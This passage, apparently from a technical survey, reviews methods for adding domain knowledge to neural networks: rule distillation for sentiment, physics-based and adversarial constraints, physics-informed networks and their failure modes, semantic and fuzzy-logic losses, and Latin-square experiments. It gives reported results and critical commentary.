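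The re-analysis does not show whether distillation helps when labels are scarce, because it used the full training set, where the teacher can add little to the true labels. The original gains with 5% or 10% of the labels could be larger than chance would produce, but checking this requires the same kind of averaging.

### Rules learned without being stated

The student's design may also explain why it learns so little of the rule. The sentiment network slides filters over the sentence, each covering a few neighbouring words, and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, without its position. Suppose the filters cover at most five words, and the words that express an opinion are more than four words away from "but". Swapping the two clauses then leaves the windows around those words almost unchanged, so the network gives nearly the same answer to both versions, although the rule requires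 opposite answers. Soft labels can't correct this because the network can barely represent the difference between the two versions.

Krishna and colleagues instead gave the same sentiment network word vectors from ELMo, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. A standard word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, but ELMo computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "awful" can reflect that a "but" comes later. They adjusted ELMo during training and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. This time, they trained all the networks only on whole sentences.

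| Word vectors | Projection | All test sentences | "But" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 85.98% | 78.69% |
| Standard | Yes | 86.54% | 83.40% |
| ELMo | No | 88.89% | 86.51% |
| ELMo | Yes | 88.96% | 87.20% |

ELMo raised accuracy by 7.8 points on "but" sentences and by about 2.3 points on the others, without being given the rule. Its predictions were also closer to the rule, with an average divergence from the projection of 0.13. Projecting them added only 0.7 points on "but" sentences, which was not statistically significant. After training, words within the same clause, A or B, had similar vectors, so the network seems to have learned where one clause ends and the next begins.

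But higher accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the rule. A classifier can correctly label "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" as negative because of the word "bad" in the first clause. In *PERCY*, Gupta and colleagues therefore estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction. They counted a sentence as a success only if the answer was correct and the clause that should decide the sentiment under the rule had contributed significantly more than the other. Every classifier succeeded on less than 25% of the test sentences. ELMo generally scored best on this measure, while BERT, a later language model, had the highest accuracy. *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2022) had reported the same pattern for 16 classifiers.

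The 25% figure probably understates how often the networks rely on the right clause. A short clause contains few words, so even a large difference between clauses may not reach statistical significance, and the tools that estimate each word's contribution are approximate. Some accuracies in *PERCY* are also surprisingly high. A network with adjusted ELMo vectors reached 97.5% on sentences with a contrast, 11 points more than Krishna and colleagues found for "but" sentences, and the different test splits hardly explain the gap. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that pretrained vectors bring the predictions much closer to the rule, perhaps for several reasons.

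### Keeping the rule at test time

The "but" rule is structure-level knowledge because it relates the network's prediction for a sentence to its prediction for a clause without specifying either one. In distillation, however, the student receives only soft labels for the training sentences. No term in its loss compares its predictions for a new sentence and that sentence's final clause, and nothing in its connections makes the two predictions agree. The teacher applies the rule directly to every new sentence, which explains why most of the gain comes from the final projection.

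The "but" rule is a soft constraint even in the teacher, because λ is 1. Deleting everything up to and including "but", in both training and testing, makes the constraint hard, since the prediction for the sentence is then the prediction for clause B. Gupta and colleagues reached 88.7% on the SST2 "but" sentences this way in 2020, close to the 89.6% that Krishna and colleagues got from projection. Hu and colleagues had found almost no benefit from using only clause B, but their figure was for a single network and all test sentences.

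A rule applied to every case also does harm in the cases where it is wrong. On "but" sentences from product reviews in the 2020 study, accuracy was 73.1% for the plain network, 72.4% with distillation, and 69.2% using only clause B, the strictest use of the rule. The uncertainty is about four to six points, so the decline may be chance. On the second set of film reviews, accuracy instead rose across the same three methods, from 74.0% to 75.1% to 76.7%.

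The benefit also depends on how clear the sentences are. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each "but" sentence in the SST2 test set. Some were ambiguous, such as "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). As the researchers removed more of the ambiguous sentences, the gain from projection shrank. On the clearest sentences, projection lowered accuracy. The plain network makes fewer mistakes on clear sentences, so the rule has less to correct, and the cases where the rule is wrong probably matter more.

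One response is to learn from the data when a rule applies. Mutual distillation, a follow-up to Hu and colleagues' method, gives the rules adjustable parameters and trains them along with the network. *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) instead trains part of the network to detect whether two clauses really contrast and, if so, to hide the less important one, including in new sentences. On tweets with contrasting clauses, this method beat both distillation and ELMo on a version of the score that checks for the right clause. But the researchers had excluded tweets whose overall sentiment differed from that of the clause the rule selects. The test therefore contained almost no exceptions to the rule, which favours any method that follows it closely.

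## Training without labels from physical and logical constraints

In rule distillation, the network still trains on true labels wherever they exist. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, removed the labels altogether. Ordinary training minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + R(f), where f(x) is the network's prediction, y the label and R the regularisation. They minimised

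Σ g(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + R(f)

instead, where g is a penalty for outputs that break a known property of the correct answers. Mei and colleagues gave this work as their one example of structure-level injection.

A correct network always satisfies the known property, but many useless networks may satisfy it too. The method works only if training finds the correct network first, or if extra terms in the loss exclude the useless ones.

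### A thrown object

In the first experiment, Stewart and Ermon filmed 65 throws of an object such as a pillow, for a total of 602 images. The network receives one small image and outputs one number, which should be the object's height. Training takes five consecutive frames at a time, 0.1 seconds apart, and uses the equation

y(t) = y₀ + v₀t + at², with a = −9.8.

The starting height y₀ and speed v₀ differ for every throw, so the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's five outputs and the parabola whose y₀ and v₀ best fit them. The printed equation omits the ½ from the usual ½at² term. This changes only the scale, so the network learns heights twice as large as the true ones in metres.

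A network that outputs the same number for every image incurs a total penalty of 0.784. The best parabola lies 0.196 below that number in the first and last frames, 0.098 above it in the second and fourth, and 0.196 above it in the middle one. Training can reduce the penalty only by raising the middle outputs relative to the outer ones. The network can't do this without using the content of the images, because it receives one image at a time and isn't told when in the throw it was taken. It has to find something in the image that moves along the right curve. A clock visible in the video would spoil the experiment, because the network could read the time t and output −9.8t², which satisfies the equation for every throw.

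On new images, the network's outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with heights the researchers marked by hand. The same network trained on labels reached 94.5%, and random outputs would reach 12.1%. The labelled task was slightly easier, because the labels were heights in pixels and the network didn't have to allow for the object's distance from the camera.

Even here, the equation doesn't fully determine the heights. Stewart and Ermon point out that it still holds if a constant is added to every height. A thrown object also moves sideways at a nearly constant speed, so its height plus any multiple of its sideways position satisfies the equation equally well. The high correlation suggests that the network's outputs mostly weren't such mixtures, but the penalty didn't prevent them, and they may explain part of the gap to 94.5%.

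The fitted parabola is a projection of the network's outputs onto the sequences that physics allows, much like the teacher in rule distillation. If the penalty used squared differences, its gradient would be the same as in ordinary training with the parabola's heights as labels. With absolute differences, the gradient is somewhat different. The parabola's heights change at every step and depend on all five outputs, so nobody could write them down as labels before training. The equation therefore relates the predictions to one another, even though a single training step looks much like training on labels.

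### A walking man

The second network had to find the horizontal position of a man walking at constant speed. The penalty is the same as in the first experiment but without the gravity term, so it measures how far five outputs are from a straight line. A constant output is also a straight line, so it has zero penalty. More generally, if the positions p satisfy the constraint, so does λp + C for any numbers λ and C, including λ = 0. In the first experiment, the gravity term ruled out constant outputs by requiring a particular curvature. Stewart and Ermon found that without a safeguard the second network always ended up with a constant output.

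The loss has two additional terms. The first rewards variation by subtracting 0.6 times the standard deviation of the five outputs. Since a network could increase this reward without limit by making its outputs larger, the second penalises outputs outside the range from 0 to 10, with a weight of 0.8. A constant output within the range has a total loss of 0, while the outputs 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 3.54 and a total loss of about −2.12.

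The data were 507 images from 11 walks. The network trained on the first half of each walk and reached a correlation of 95.4% on the second half. When trained with labels, it reached 99.8% on the training images but only 80.5% on the second half, so it had overfitted. The result suggests that a constraint can be harder to overfit than a few hundred labels. It doesn't show that the equation is better than labels, because Stewart and Ermon expected a well-trained network with labels to be nearly perfect.

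The test was also lenient because the researchers fitted a separate scale and offset for each walk before measuring the correlation. At constant speed, the man's true position changes linearly with time, so any output that changes steadily during a walk scores well, even if it increases to the right in one scene and to the left in another.

### Peach implies Mario

In the third experiment, each image showed some of four video-game characters. Yoshi and Bowser appeared at random, but the images followed the logical rule that Mario was always present when Peach was. Two networks were trained to detect whether an image contained Peach and whether it contained Mario, with a penalty for outputs that indicated Peach without Mario.

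Two networks that always answer "yes" satisfy this rule, so Stewart and Ermon added three terms:

- The answers should stay the same when the image is flipped at random, which favours detecting a character over detecting its location.
- The answers should vary across each batch of 16 images.
- The answers should be spread over the three combinations that the rule allows: both characters, only Mario, and neither. In the printed formula, the two occurrences of 1/3 cancel, probably because of a sign error, but the intention seems to be that each combination covers about a third of the images.

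These terms still allow a wrong solution. Suppose the first network detects Peach correctly, and the second outputs "yes" when Peach and Mario are both present or both absent. The second network then predicts Mario in images without him and misses him when he appears without Peach. The outputs still satisfy the rule for every image, and all three combinations still occur. A later section covers such unintended solutions in general.

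Stewart and Ermon excluded this one by changing the networks. Each had to base its answer on a single small region of the image, and if the first network detected Peach, the second could not use a region close to the one where the first had detected her. A single region can show that Mario is present but not that both characters are absent. With this restriction and all three terms, the networks described all 128 test images correctly. Training failed if any one of the terms was removed.

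### How much supervision the extra terms carry

| Task | Added to the main constraint | Result without labels | Result with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown object | Only ordinary regularisation | 90.1% correlation | 94.5% correlation |
| Walking man | Reward for variation, limits on the range | 95.4% correlation | 80.5% correlation |
| Game characters | Three terms, one region per answer | All 128 images correct | Not reported |

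The equation provides nearly all the supervision for the thrown object. For the game characters, most of the supervision probably comes from the additions, which push each network to detect some character that is present in some images and absent from others. The rule then identifies the pair, because Peach and Mario are the only pair in which one character never appears without the other. This works in artificial images with four characters, but ordinary photographs contain far more objects that tend to occur together.

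Stewart and Ermon say that designing the penalty and the extra terms "is a form of supervision" and can take a lot of time. However, this effort doesn't grow with the number of images. For 602 images, the time saved is small, since marking the heights at ten seconds each would take less than two hours. The saving would be much larger for a million images, or if the same equation worked for many new collections.

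They used labels only for evaluation, but evaluation matters more here than usual. A constant output is easy to notice, but a network that mistakes "neither character" for Mario has a low loss and varied answers, so someone has to compare its answers with some images to find the mistake. Without any labels, researchers would have no reliable way to know when they had added enough terms to the loss.

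All three main constraints are relations between the network's outputs, and the loss checks them only on the training images. For a new throw, the network predicts each height separately, and nothing makes the heights form a parabola. In *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022) therefore class physical penalties in the loss as a soft way of using knowledge, and recommend changing the network's architecture when the knowledge must hold strictly.

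### Learning the constraint from simulated outputs

Some properties are hard to write as formulas, such as the way a person's legs move during a side-kick. Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction*, replaced the formula with a second network, the discriminator, which learns the constraint from examples of plausible outputs. A simulator produces these examples, and they don't belong to any particular image. The discriminator gives each sequence of outputs a score D and trains to increase

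(average D for simulated sequences) − (average D for the main network's sequences).

The main network trains to reduce this difference, so its outputs gradually become harder to distinguish from the simulated ones.

The researchers first tracked a pendulum in a video of 170 frames. They noticed that a full swing took about 12 frames and wrote a simulator that produced swings of 10 to 14 frames with a fixed amplitude. Without labels, the network reached a correlation of 96.3% with the true position, compared with 96.6% for a hand-written constraint. It needed no separate reward for variation, since a constant sequence looks nothing like a swing. But a network can't learn to tell left from right from the simulated examples, because the mirror image of a swing is also a swing.

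A harder task was to locate the hips, knees and feet of people doing a jump and side-kick. The simulator represented the legs as a widening trapezoid. Ren and colleagues had 28 groups of training frames and varied how many had labels. The table gives the share of joints located within 10% of the body's height or width, whichever was larger, averaged over the six joints.

| Labelled groups | Labels only | Labels and learned constraint |
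|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 66% |
| 1 | 52% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 7 | 84% | 90% |
| 28 | 93% | 95% |

Without labels, the network found the right shape of the legs but placed it slightly off. The constraint determines how the joints relate to one another but not where they are in the image, so a shifted trapezoid is as plausible as a correctly placed one. A single labelled group gave enough information about position to correct most of the error.

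### Physics-informed networks

Physics-informed neural networks apply the same idea to differential equations. A simple example is the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0,

which describes a wave u that moves at speed β without changing shape. The network receives a position x and a time t and outputs u. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute how u changes with x and t, and so how far the left side is from zero at any point. The loss is the average square of this error, called the residual, at chosen "collocation points", plus the squared error on known values at the start and at the edges.

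Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced the method under the name "physics informed neural networks" in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. One of their tests used Burgers' equation, which describes fluids and traffic and whose solutions can develop sudden jumps. With 100 known values and 10,000 collocation points, the network's solution had a relative error of 0.067%.

The 100 known values are labels, though they cover only the start and the edges. They are essential because they exclude the trivial solution u = 0 everywhere, which satisfies Burgers' equation exactly. The reward for variation served the same purpose in the walking-man example.

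Raissi and colleagues warned that training is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and their results were erratic. Using the same 100 known values, they got an error of 6.6% with 2,000 collocation points and 27% with 4,000.

### Low loss, wrong solution

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) later reported failures on much simpler problems. One test used the convection equation with a starting wave of sin x, for which the exact solution is sin(x − βt).

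| Speed β | Error, ordinary training | Error, speed increased gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

In the last column, the network first learned a slow wave and then faster ones. Both columns used the same network, so it could represent the solution, but ordinary training failed to find it. In a typical failure, the network matches the wave at the start and then outputs almost zero, which again satisfies the equation.

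Researchers disagree about the cause. Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the equation makes the loss very hard to minimise, so training gets stuck. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blamed rounding. Their optimiser stopped when changes fell below 10⁻⁷, but standard 32-bit numbers near 1 can't represent changes that small, so it stopped too early. Switching to 64-bit numbers reduced the error for β = 50 from 69% to 0.6%.

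In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) measured the residual between the collocation points as well as at them. In the failed networks, it was small at the points and large between them, and the loss on the training points fell while the loss on 10,000 other points stayed high. They used 400 points inside the domain for the convection equation. If these form a 20-by-20 grid, a wave with β = 50 moves about 40% of its wavelength between one row of points and the next. This leaves plenty of room for the network's output to switch from the wave to zero between rows, where the training loss doesn't measure the residual.

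Their remedy was to penalise the slope of the residual at each point, so that a network that satisfies the equation there also nearly satisfies it close by. This resembles the penalty on steep outputs that Bishop derived from training on noisy inputs. Ordinary weight decay also prevented the failure, even with 32-bit numbers. Combining the slope penalty with 64-bit numbers reduced the error for β = 50 to about 0.0005%, using 800 points in total instead of more than 10,000.

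The two explanations are partly compatible. Xu and colleagues used a dense grid of 10,201 points, which limits overfitting. On the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string, Andersen and Matsubara found that training with 64-bit numbers failed on a grid of only 144 points but worked once they added the slope penalty. Higher precision seems to help the optimiser make progress, but it can't reveal violations at points that training doesn't check.

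This is the clearest evidence that enforcing an equation only at sampled inputs can miss violations between them. The training loss did not reveal these violations, but checking the equation at many new points after training would.

### Equations as supervision in 2025 and 2026

Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* that physics-informed networks "remain difficult to train reliably on challenging PDEs" (partial differential equations). They tried to reconstruct high-frequency sound in molten metal with six kinds of network. Five generally failed, even with 64-bit numbers and a better optimiser. The sixth, a shallow network built from polynomials, had an error of around 1%. All six were supervised by 136 values of the solution from conventional simulation software as well as by the equation.

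The method has had more success at finding particular solutions that mathematicians want to study. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for fluid flows that start smooth and develop infinite gradients in finite time. For a simplified one-dimensional model, they reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. They stress that they were not using the networks as general-purpose solvers.

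Trivial solutions are still a problem in this work. *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026), a post on the blog Anima on AI, describes them as a common failure in the search for a stable singularity in a fluid without viscosity or boundaries. Its researchers combined constraints to steer the network away from trivial solutions and found a candidate. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the candidate promising and apparently stable in numerical tests, but noted that there was still no rigorous proof of its stability.

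Wang and colleagues avoided trivial solutions partly by building known properties into the network. They transformed its inputs so that the solution had the right symmetry, and multiplied its output by a factor that made it fade at the right rate far from the centre. These properties hold at every point, whatever the weights. The differential equation was enforced only through a penalty, so they still had to check on a dense grid after training how well the network satisfied it.

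## Logical formulas turned into a loss function

The error in a physical equation can be measured as the difference between its two sides, but a logical formula is either true or false. Before gradient descent can use a formula, it has to be translated into a number that changes gradually with the network's outputs. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "differentiable logic" for a notation for rules combined with such a translation. Of the two main translations, one treats the outputs as probabilities and the other treats them as degrees of truth.

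### Semantic loss

Suppose a network has separate outputs of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "horse", and the rule is that exactly one of them is correct. If one draws each answer independently with these probabilities, three combinations satisfy the rule:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only cat | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Only dog | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| Only horse | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

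Together they have a probability of 0.488. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.717. It falls to zero only when the network is certain of a combination that the rule allows. Logicians call a combination that satisfies a formula a model of that formula, so adding up the probabilities of all the models is called weighted model counting.

The gradient with respect to each output's net input is the output minus the probability of that answer given that exactly one answer is correct. This conditional probability is 0.336/0.488 = 0.69 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.11 for "horse", so a training step raises "cat" and lowers the other two. Cross-entropy with the labels 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11 would have the same gradient. The teacher in rule distillation would also predict these labels if the rule were a hard constraint, and the semantic loss equals the Kullback–Leibler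 divergence between that teacher and the network. However, the labels change with every step and depend on all three outputs.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* derives its loss from a list of requirements and proves that only this function and its multiples meet them all. One requirement is that a stricter formula never has a lower loss. Another is that a formula stating a single answer, such as "this is a cat", gives the ordinary cross-entropy, which makes labels a special case of rules. These requirements imply that formulas that are true in exactly the same cases, such as "not both cat and dog" and "if cat, then not dog", have the same loss.

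### Counting with circuits

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A grid of 16 points has 24 connections between neighbours, so there are over 16 million combinations to check against a rule about which connections form a path. Even deciding whether a formula has any model is a hard problem, and counting the models is at least as hard.

Multiplying the probabilities of a formula's parts does not avoid the problem. "Exactly one of three" is usually written as "at least one, and not both cat and dog, and not both cat and horse, and not both dog and horse". With the outputs above, these four parts have probabilities of 0.776, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.94. Their product is 0.526 rather than the correct 0.488, because the parts share outputs and so are not independent.

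Compilation rewrites the formula as a circuit in which parts joined by "and" share no network outputs, and alternatives joined by "or" can never both be true. Replacing every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition then gives the formula's exact probability. A pass up the circuit computes the loss, and a pass down computes the gradients, both in time proportional to the circuit's size. For "exactly one of n", the work grows in proportion to n instead of n².

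The difficult step is now compiling the formula into a circuit, which happens before training. For some formulas the circuit is too large to build, which is why *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) could use semantic loss on only one of its four tasks.

### What the semantic loss achieved

The first experiments applied the exactly-one rule to unlabelled images. The table gives test accuracy in percent. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, FASHION of pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. Ladder networks were a leading method at the time for learning from partly labelled data.

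| Images and number of labels | Labelled images only | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FASHION, 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| FASHION, 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 79.6 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for semantic loss comes from a single run. When all labels were available, semantic loss made no real difference on any of the three datasets.

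Little of these large gains seems to come from logic. The researchers also tried an older penalty that contains no rule and only rewards confident predictions. With 100 labels on MNIST, it reached 96.3% accuracy, which is about nine tenths of the improvement from the exactly-one rule. That rule works in much the same way, by pushing the network to choose one class for every picture. If the network's first guesses are mostly wrong, this should make it more confident in its mistakes. The researchers did not expect the same benefit without a strong network to start from.

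Two harder tasks tested the rule itself. In the first, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on the 16-point grid with some connections removed, and the rule required a valid path between those points. In the second, the network had to predict how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the rule required a valid ranking.

| Task | Single outputs correct | Whole answer correct | Rule satisfied |
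|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.1% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
| Rankings, labels only | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 72.4% | 13.6% | 55.3% |

All the training examples had labels, so the rule added no facts about any single answer. It still multiplied the number of completely correct answers, though it slightly reduced accuracy on single outputs. Ordinary training scores each connection separately, so a path with one connection missing counts as 96% correct even though it is useless. Even with the rule, 30% of the predicted paths and 45% of the rankings were invalid.

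### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic computes with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, as the soft logic in rule distillation does. "Not a" is again 1 − a, but the other connectives have several versions, of which these are the best known:

| | a and b | a or b | if a, then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
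| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |

Computing a truth value takes one pass through the formula as written, without counting its models. In Logic Tensor Networks, a framework from 2016, neural networks supply the truth values of basic statements such as "this object is a chair", and training maximises the truth of a set of formulas. The labels can also be included as formulas in this set, in which case the formulas replace the usual loss entirely.

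DL2, a system from 2019, measures how far a formula is from being satisfied, rather than how true it is. The statement p ≥ 0.95 has a loss of max(0.95 − p, 0), "and" adds the losses of its parts, and "or" multiplies them. The resulting loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. This makes it easy to write rules about numbers, such as limits on a predicted distance.

This method is simple, but its result depends on how one writes the formula. For "exactly one of three", written as above, the product operators give 0.526, the value obtained by ignoring shared outputs. The Łukasiewicz operators can give the rule a value of 1 even when the prediction is uninformative. Suppose a network outputs 0.1 for each of ten classes. "At least one" has the value min(10 × 0.1, 1) = 1, and "not both" has the value min(0.9 + 0.9, 1) = 1 for every pair. The prediction therefore satisfies the rule perfectly,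 although its semantic loss is about 0.95. This probably explains a failed comparison in the semantic-loss experiments. One fuzzy version of the rule always had the value 1, and another stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither provided a usable training signal.

### Denying the premise

Most expert rules are implications, which have their own problem. A network that outputs 0.9 for "shark" and 0.1 for "fish" clearly breaks the rule that every shark is a fish. The table shows how much it helps to lower "shark" or raise "fish" by 0.01.

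| Translation | Value at 0.9 and 0.1 | After lowering "shark" to 0.89 | After raising "fish" to 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product truth | 0.190 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Łukasiewicz truth | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| DL2 cost | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Semantic loss | 1.661 | 1.614 | 1.614 |

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) proved in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that all fuzzy implications built as "not a, or b" reward denying the premise exactly as much as asserting the conclusion whenever the conclusion's value equals one minus the premise's. *NASP-T* (2025) uses the Łukasiewicz version to classify aviation safety reports. It penalises a prediction by max(0, p_a − p_b), weighted by an empirical confidence in the rule, such as 0.85 for "engine failure leads to an emergency landing". A network can reduce this penalty just as easily by overlooking engine failures as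 by predicting emergency landings.

Training often lowers the rule's premise more than it raises the conclusion. If both outputs end in the logistic function and "fish" is at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the product truth value is ten times as sensitive to the net input of "shark" as to that of "fish". Once training has pushed an output close to zero, it is hard to raise again.

Van Krieken and colleagues discuss the rule that all ravens are black. When a network labels an object as a raven but not as black, it has most likely misclassified something else as a raven, because the world contains far more non-black objects than ravens. Lowering the score for "raven" is therefore usually right, but it teaches the network little about ravens and can produce odd compromises. For example, gradient descent on the product implication can move the scores from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" to 0.3 and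 1, so the network's output is that the object is certainly black but probably not a raven.

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) proves that a broad class of fuzzy losses still decrease when the network lowers the truth value of a premise that is already almost false. For a rule about ravens, the small updates this causes add up over thousands of pictures without ravens.

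### Which operators work

Van Krieken and colleagues compared operators on MNIST, with 1% of the images labelled. They added rules such as "if both pictures show a zero, they show the same digit", and the network also learned to judge whether two pictures matched. Without the rules, it recognised 95.2% of the digits.

The choice of operator for combining a rule's groundings into one value for "for all" mattered most. With the other operators fixed, accuracy was 86.6% with the minimum, 78.2% with the Łukasiewicz operator and 96.3% with the logarithm of the product. The minimum has a gradient only for the grounding with the lowest truth value, which may be a real exception to the rule, such as a raven covered in red paint. The Łukasiewicz operator has no gradient unless the average truth value is very high, above 0.99 for 100 groundings. The logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms,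 as in cross-entropy, so every grounding contributes to the gradient.

Gödel logic has a second implication that avoids the problem of denied premises by leaving the premise unchanged. It has the same gradient as the Łukasiewicz implication for the conclusion and none for the premise. It reached only 90.5%, against 96.0% for the Łukasiewicz version, because it raised the truth values of many false conclusions. The best result, 98.0%, used more rules and a mixture of operators that does not obey the usual laws of logic.

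*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) repeated the comparison on a task in which the network is given two digits and learns only from their sum. The product operators again did best, with 91.7% of digits correct, compared with 87.5% for Łukasiewicz and 82.9% for Gödel.

### Satisfying a rule vacuously

An implication is vacuously true when its premise is false, whatever its conclusion. A network can therefore satisfy a rule by predicting that its premise is false for every input. Li and colleagues showed this by removing the label from every 6 in MNIST and adding the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it shows a 6. Takemura and Inoue later repeated the test with more methods. All figures are percentages.

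| Experiment | Method | All digits correct | Upside-down sixes not taken for a 9 | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Labels only | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| | Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| | Their own method | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue | Labels only | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| | Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
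| | Li and colleagues' method | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| | Their own method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on nearly every 6 but recognised none of them. The labelled pictures never show a 6, so training on them pushes the output for 6 towards zero, and the easiest way to satisfy the rule is then to lower the output for 9. The rule also reduced accuracy over all digits to below that of the network without it.

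Li and colleagues' remedy gives each alternative in an "or" its own weight. The rule's loss becomes τ times the loss for "not a 9" plus (1 − τ) times the loss for "a 6", and training adjusts τ together with the network. A further change automatically balances the rule's loss against the ordinary loss. In their experiment, the weights moved to the correct alternative for sixes. But the rule's loss is lowest when all the weight is on the alternative with the lower loss, so the formula doesn't favour the correct one. In Takemura and Inoue's rerun, which trained on 10,000 examples for five passes, the method recognised no sixes. The difference in training may explain the failure.

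Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to a direct link between each output and one logical statement, in contrast to fuzzy methods. Their results only partly support this explanation. Their method computes "and" with the Łukasiewicz operator, so it is a form of fuzzy logic. NeurASP, another system with direct links, also recognised no sixes. When they hid the 9 instead of the 6, their method recognised 65.6% of the nines. The experiments show that some training methods avoid vacuous solutions, but the reason is still unclear.

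### Latin squares

How much a rule helps may depend on how much of it the network is given and on the number of training examples. Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, varied both in a controlled experiment. The task was to complete a 10-by-10 Latin square, in which each row and column must contain every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The network receives a partly filled square and proposes one more entry. A solver then checks whether the square can still be completed.

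The researchers took 10,000 finished squares apart one entry at a time, which produced about 730,000 examples, and set a quarter aside for testing. They trained one network on the examples alone, one with the row rule and one with both rules. The loss was

cross-entropy + λ · Σ (C − f)²,

where f is the output for placing a certain number in a certain cell. C is 0 if the rules exclude that entry, given the numbers already in the square, and 1 otherwise. The sum covers all 1,000 combinations of cell and number.

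The network without rules did far better than random guessing but got noticeably worse when about 60% of the square was full. Adding both rules clearly improved its proposals, and the row rule alone provided about half of the improvement. With only 50,000 examples, the network without rules got much worse, while the one with both rules lost little. The same happened when the researchers produced about 700,000 examples from only 100 finished squares by taking each apart in many orders. This was almost the same number of examples as in the original training set, so the network without rules got worse because the examples were less varied.

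The rules about rows and columns are relations, but the network receives them as labels. For a given partial square, C is a fixed list of zeros and ones that could be computed before training and stored with the example. C is therefore instance-level knowledge, which helps explain the large effect, since cross-entropy supplies one correct entry per example and the added term supplies 1,000 targets. Some of these targets are wrong, because an entry can obey the rules now and still make the square impossible to complete. Silvestri and colleagues accept these errors and rely on the cross-entropy term to correct them, since it uses only entries from finished squares.

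They also applied the rules after training, by removing excluded entries from the network's choices. This greatly improved random guessing but hardly changed the results of any trained network, even the one trained without rules. The networks had apparently learned to avoid most direct violations, and their remaining mistakes were entries that cause problems only later, which checking the rows and columns can't detect.

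### Rules on new inputs

In most of these losses, unlike in the Latin squares, the knowledge remains a relation between outputs, so it is structure-level. Training enforces it only at sampled inputs. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that even the truth value of a rule about all objects changes from batch to batch. After training, the formula is not used to make predictions, so the network can violate it.

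How often trained networks satisfy a logical rule varies greatly. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues required the total probability of each group of classes, such as people or fish, to be close to either 0 or 100%. One standard network trained without a logical loss satisfied the rule on 48.5% of pictures. This rose to 78.4% with DL2 and 87.2% with their own method. For another network, DL2 lowered the figure from 63.0% to 31.2%.

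Following a rule more closely can also make predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the shortest distances in a graph, using the rules that distances are the same in both directions and that a direct route is never longer than a detour. DL2 raised the share of satisfied rules from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the mean squared error rose from 8.9 to 14.2. Their own method satisfied 69.0% and reduced the error to 7.1.

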